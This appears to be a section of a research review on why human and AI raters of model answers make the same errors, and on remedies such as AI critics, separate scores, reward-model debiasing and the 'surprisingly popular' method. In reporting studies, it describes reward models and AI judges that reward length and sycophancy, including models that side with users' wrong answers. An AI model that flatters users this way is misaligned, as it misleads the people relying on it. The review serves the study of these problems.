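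They were not specialists either, since Wu and Aji had removed questions that needed special knowledge. Some evidence suggests that specialists judge differently in their own fields. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024) reports that an AI judge agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both dietetics and mental health, significantly more often than it agreed with specialists in those subjects. But this does not show that the specialists cared less about style. Miletić and Falk's experts, reading about their own field, still found polished passages clearer and more exciting. To settle this, an experiment would need to give the same specialists flawed answers both inside and outside their field.

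Finding real experts is also a problem. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), crowd workers decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Those who had declared expertise in English were right 68.5% of the time, compared with 69.0% for those who had not. Local students with training in English reached 80.8%, although English was their second language. The researchers suspect that the recruitment platform had not made clear what it meant by expertise.

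### Attention, time and sources

Expert raters can't catch an error in a sentence they don't read. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, so that 300 participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Participants skipped more words towards the end of an answer, and more in the answer they rejected (about 22 words on average) than in the one they chose (about 16). They often decided partway through reading, so they may miss a false statement in the last paragraph.

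Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, recorded the eye movements of 24 people, all with at least a master's degree, as they compared answers. Here too, participants read preferred and rejected answers differently. They could decline up to 15 of 45 requests if they felt unqualified. Projects that collect preference ratings could copy this rule, because a rater who can skip an unfamiliar subject has less reason to judge by tone. Neither study checked whether the answers were true.

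There is little direct evidence that giving raters more time reduces shared errors. de Langis and colleagues found that raters who disagreed had read slightly more slowly than those who agreed (338 against 315 milliseconds per word), which they interpret as uncertainty. The slower readers may have judged better or worse, since raters can agree on a wrong judgment. The experiments on misleading answers did not vary how much time judges had. Extra time probably helps most when raters have something to check the answer against.

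*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that adding sources to an AI system's answers made people rely more on correct answers and less on wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, participants did best if they saw sources without an explanation. The paper suggests that some noticed a conflict between the answer and its sources and took time to resolve it. But other participants said that just having sources made an answer more credible, so a list of links can bias raters as length does. Sources help only if raters open them and the sources don't repeat the answer's mistake. Under those conditions, sources can reduce shared errors even if developers don't know which bias caused them and every rater has that bias.

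### Paying for accuracy and scoring it separately

A bonus for accuracy gives raters a reason to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) reports that, in an experiment with 114 participants, a larger bonus for doing the task properly reduced overreliance on an AI system. But some bonuses also make people rely less on an AI system where it does better than they do. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested two schemes that rewarded people for solving tasks themselves. On tasks that people do better than the AI system, a measure of reliance fell from 0.22 to 0.15 under the first scheme and 0.13 under the second. On tasks that the AI system does better, it fell from 0.73 to 0.30 under the first and 0.52 under the second. Some participants also collected the bonus by choosing to solve a task themselves and then copying the AI system's recommendation.

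Paying for correct ratings avoids that trick, but the developer must know the right answer to at least some of the questions. Payment also only makes raters try harder, so a higher fee won't help a rater who has no way to find out when New Zealand women got the vote.

Another proposal is to replace the overall score with separate scores, so that a liking for length or style cannot hide a low mark for accuracy. Wu and Aji tried this with accuracy, helpfulness and language. With a single score, GPT-4 rated a long answer with three minor errors above a short correct one, by 1206 to 1096. When GPT-4 judged accuracy alone, the short correct answer led by 1158 to 993. On accuracy alone, crowd workers still rated the long answer higher, by 1036 to 963, and experts rated the two almost equally.

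GPT-4 had apparently detected the errors but given more weight to other qualities, whereas the crowd had missed them. Scoring each quality separately can therefore correct how raters weigh qualities, but it can't make them notice errors they miss. Hosking and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their raters missed most errors even when given a list of error types. Separate scoring works only if developers know which quality raters neglect and raters can judge that quality when asked.

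### Whether AI judges add independent eyes

AI models are cheap, read answers to the end and get many more dates right than a typical rater. If their errors were independent of people's, adding them to a panel would bring useful diversity.

AI judges choose differently from people. In Wu and Aji's experiment, GPT-4 and Claude-1 had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.51 with each other, but only 0.09 to 0.14 with the crowd and the experts. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found a similar pattern for a healthcare chatbot. Two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other and about 0.13 with human scores, and the AI judges gave nearly everything high marks.

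Low agreement does not show independence, however, because careless or random human ratings would also produce it. Independence depends on whether people and AI models make the same mistakes on the same answers. In the table of flawed answers, both AI models would choose the long answer with minor errors over the short correct one about two thirds of the time, more often than the crowd would. They would also usually choose well-written falsehoods over ungrammatical truths, which the experts would not. A panel of crowd workers and these two models would therefore have agreed on the wrong answer.

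The preference for length appears in later models too. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) compared AI judges' choices between long answers to open-ended questions with human preferences gathered from Reddit, Stack Exchange, Arena and an earlier study. GPT-4o agreed with people about 69% of the time. In 248 of the 419 cases where it disagreed, it chose the longer answer and people chose the shorter one. The same was true of 248 of 432 disagreements for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 232 of 431 for Llama 4 Scout.

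If people had picked the longer answer in exactly half of all pairs, unbiased disagreements would split evenly, and GPT-4o would be unlikely to favour the longer answer in 248 of 419 disagreements by chance. If people had mostly preferred shorter answers, some of that imbalance would appear even if GPT-4o were unbiased. As with Arena's votes, the longer answer may also have been the better one. Jahan and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicted people's choices from nine qualities of the answers, almost as well as GPT-4o did. Coherence and completeness had weights of 0.59 and 0.41, while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. An AI judge that matched these voters perfectly would therefore share their apparent indifference to factual errors.

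AI judges also respond differently from people to some features. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four AI judges favoured longer answers, by 5.9 to 11.2 percentage points. Human judges reacted strongly against the number of citations in an answer and mismatches in them, but the AI judges did not. When GPT-4o played the PRISM-X participants, however, it rewarded length and sycophancy about as much as real people did.

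Adding AI judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which means they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Errors were even more correlated among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Analyses that ignored this correlation found a significant difference between two systems in up to 28% of comparisons where a proper analysis found none. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model, a different kind of AI judge.

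A judge that shares an error with the model it is judging marks the error as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, for this reason, AI judges systematically overestimate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from their own company.

Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of trusted examples and using the results to choose the voting method. This doesn't require a theory of the bias, but the examples must be verified and numerous enough to include the kind of question that the judges get wrong together.

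### A case where people and AI did better together

The clearest success comes from a task in which the AI judge looked things up. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people recruited online checked 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of about five and a half ratings per sentence was right 80.6% of the time. Five independent raters with the same average accuracy would have reached about 90%, so pooling brought little more than a third of the gain expected from independent raters.

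The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence on each and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right 87.7% of the time overall, but only 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. The human majority was right 71.3% of the time on those sentences, so giving just those to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

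People and the AI rater therefore made errors on partly different sentences, and a panel needs raters whose errors differ. The gain also depended on knowing where the AI rater was weak. An overconfident AI rater would keep the sentences it got wrong, and an ordinary vote between people and the AI rater would not have shown which to follow. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold by comparing results on the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

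Showing the human raters the AI system's search results and quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised the overall figure to 91.3%. Showing them its explanation, confidence and verdict led them to rely on the AI too much. But as raters improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and assistance that included verdicts became harmful. A procedure tuned on new raters may need retuning once they gain experience.

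### AI critics

An AI critic points out flaws in an answer and leaves the rating to a person. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), raters without help found flaws in 54% of model-written answers and gave the answers an average score of 5.6. Raters with a critic found flaws in 78% and gave an average score of 4.9, in about the same time. Most of the flaws they reported drew on the critic's suggestions, and they edited only 15.3% of the suggestions they used.

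The largest increases were in minor flaws and in complaints about what an answer left out. Complaints about accuracy rose only modestly. Such a critic could even strengthen a preference for length, because omissions are usually fixed by making the answer longer. The researchers had also trained the critic on data from the same pool of raters. It helped them be as careful as they could be, but it had no separate source of information on facts that the whole pool gets wrong.

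McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tested OpenAI's critics on computer code, where a claimed fault is easier to verify. The critics caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code. They also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", most of it unrelated to code. Errors that raters all miss in such data would otherwise be used to train the model. But the critics sometimes invented bugs, which could lead a rater to reject a sound answer. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer.

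A mistaken critic can mislead people as easily as the original answer does. In an experiment reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants tended to move their answers towards the AI system's guess. Showing them the system's arguments for both possible answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but it helped when the guess was wrong, according to an exploratory analysis. Showing arguments for both answers may therefore be a safer default than giving a single verdict when the critic's reliability is unknown.

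*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared the limitations that AI models and specialists listed for cancer research papers. The models named similar limitations, while the specialists named different, complementary ones. Three of the models also found between one and three errors in the presentation of results that a human evaluator had missed, so each side offered some criticism that the other had not. Developers can use a critic without first identifying the bias they want to correct, but the critic must not have that bias itself.

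### Removing a known bias from the reward model

Developers can also accept biased ratings and correct the reward model that learns from them. Arena's style control makes a similar correction to rankings. It is hard to know how large these corrections should be.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer each correct answer to the wrong one equally often. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer models had been trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, but they penalised long answers so much that they sometimes scored concise wrong answers above wordy correct ones.

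Fein and colleagues corrected the finished models directly. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. They averaged this list over padded correct answers and over concise correct answers, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the direction p that stands for wordiness. They then replaced h with

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

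where p·h measures how far the answer lies along that direction and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 1 the wordiness component disappears.

A toy model shows why the strength α matters. Suppose h has only two components, accuracy and length, and the score is 0.5 × accuracy + 0.3 × length. A long false answer (0, 2) scores 0.6, higher than a short true one (1, 0), which scores 0.5. With α = 1, the long false answer's score drops to 0, so the short true one scores higher. With α = 2, the length component changes sign, so a long true answer (1, 2) scores 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, lower than a short false one (0, 0), which scores 0.

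Real reward models were just as sensitive to the strength of the correction, and a setting that improved one model could harm another. The researchers added a low, medium or high confidence label to correct answers, then measured the correlation between the label each reward model preferred and whether that model could pick the right answer. For one model, the correlation rose from 0.18 without a correction to 0.39 at α = 1, then fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For another, a full-strength correction reduced it from 0.35 to 0.13.

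The method reduced the penalty for hedging. Before correction, all five models preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer with an expression of doubt, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was the hedged one. An answer like "I think it was New Zealand" would have been penalized. Removing the length direction helped less. When reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to each mathematics problem, the average link between length and reward almost vanished, from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%, because removing a misleading cue does not give the model knowledge it lacks.

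The correction did not work well on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models sided with the user on 24% to 63% of the questions they would otherwise have got right. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also making the models agree less with users who were right, or making them worse in some other way. They suggest that the models represent agreement and correctness in overlapping ways, which is plausible because users in preference data are often right.

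This approach does not require unbiased raters, but developers must know about the bias and be able to write pairs of answers that differ in little else. They can do this for length and hedging. The reward model keeps biases that nobody has thought of, and biases towards features that cannot be varied without changing what the answer says.

### Asking raters what others will say

Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a method in 2017 that works without a list of known biases. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method selects the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than the group had predicted. The idea is that people who know an unobvious truth often also know that most others have got it wrong.

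In the example about votes for women, 70% of raters choose Finland and 30% choose New Zealand. Suppose that those who chose Finland expect 85% of others to agree with them. Those who chose New Zealand know the date, but they can see how persuasive the long answer is and expect 80% of others to fall for it. The average prediction for Finland is

$$0.7 \times 85\% + 0.3 \times 80\% = 83.5\%$$

Finland got 70% of the vote, less than the group predicted. New Zealand got 30%, more than the predicted 16.5%, so the method selects New Zealand even though it lost the vote.

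The result depends on the informed minority knowing that it is a minority. If New Zealanders learn the date at school and assume that most other people do too, they might expect only 30% to choose Finland. The average prediction for Finland then falls to 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 30% = 68.5%. Since 70% actually chose Finland, which is more than predicted, the method selects that false answer. With the other figures fixed, the method selects New Zealand only if those who chose it expect more than 35% of people to choose Finland.

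The method also fails when no rater has the missing knowledge. Suppose the 30% who chose New Zealand merely dislike long answers and assume that most people share their taste. They will predict low support for Finland, and Finland will win again. The method also cannot distinguish an informed minority from a mistaken one. If 70% of raters chose the correct answer and the rest believed a myth while knowing that few others did, the same predictions of 85% and 80% would make the myth surprisingly popular.

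For preference data, the method would add a second question to every comparison. The method could reveal an error that most raters make but some recognize, and it would benefit from differences in what raters know, which is the kind of diversity that matters here.
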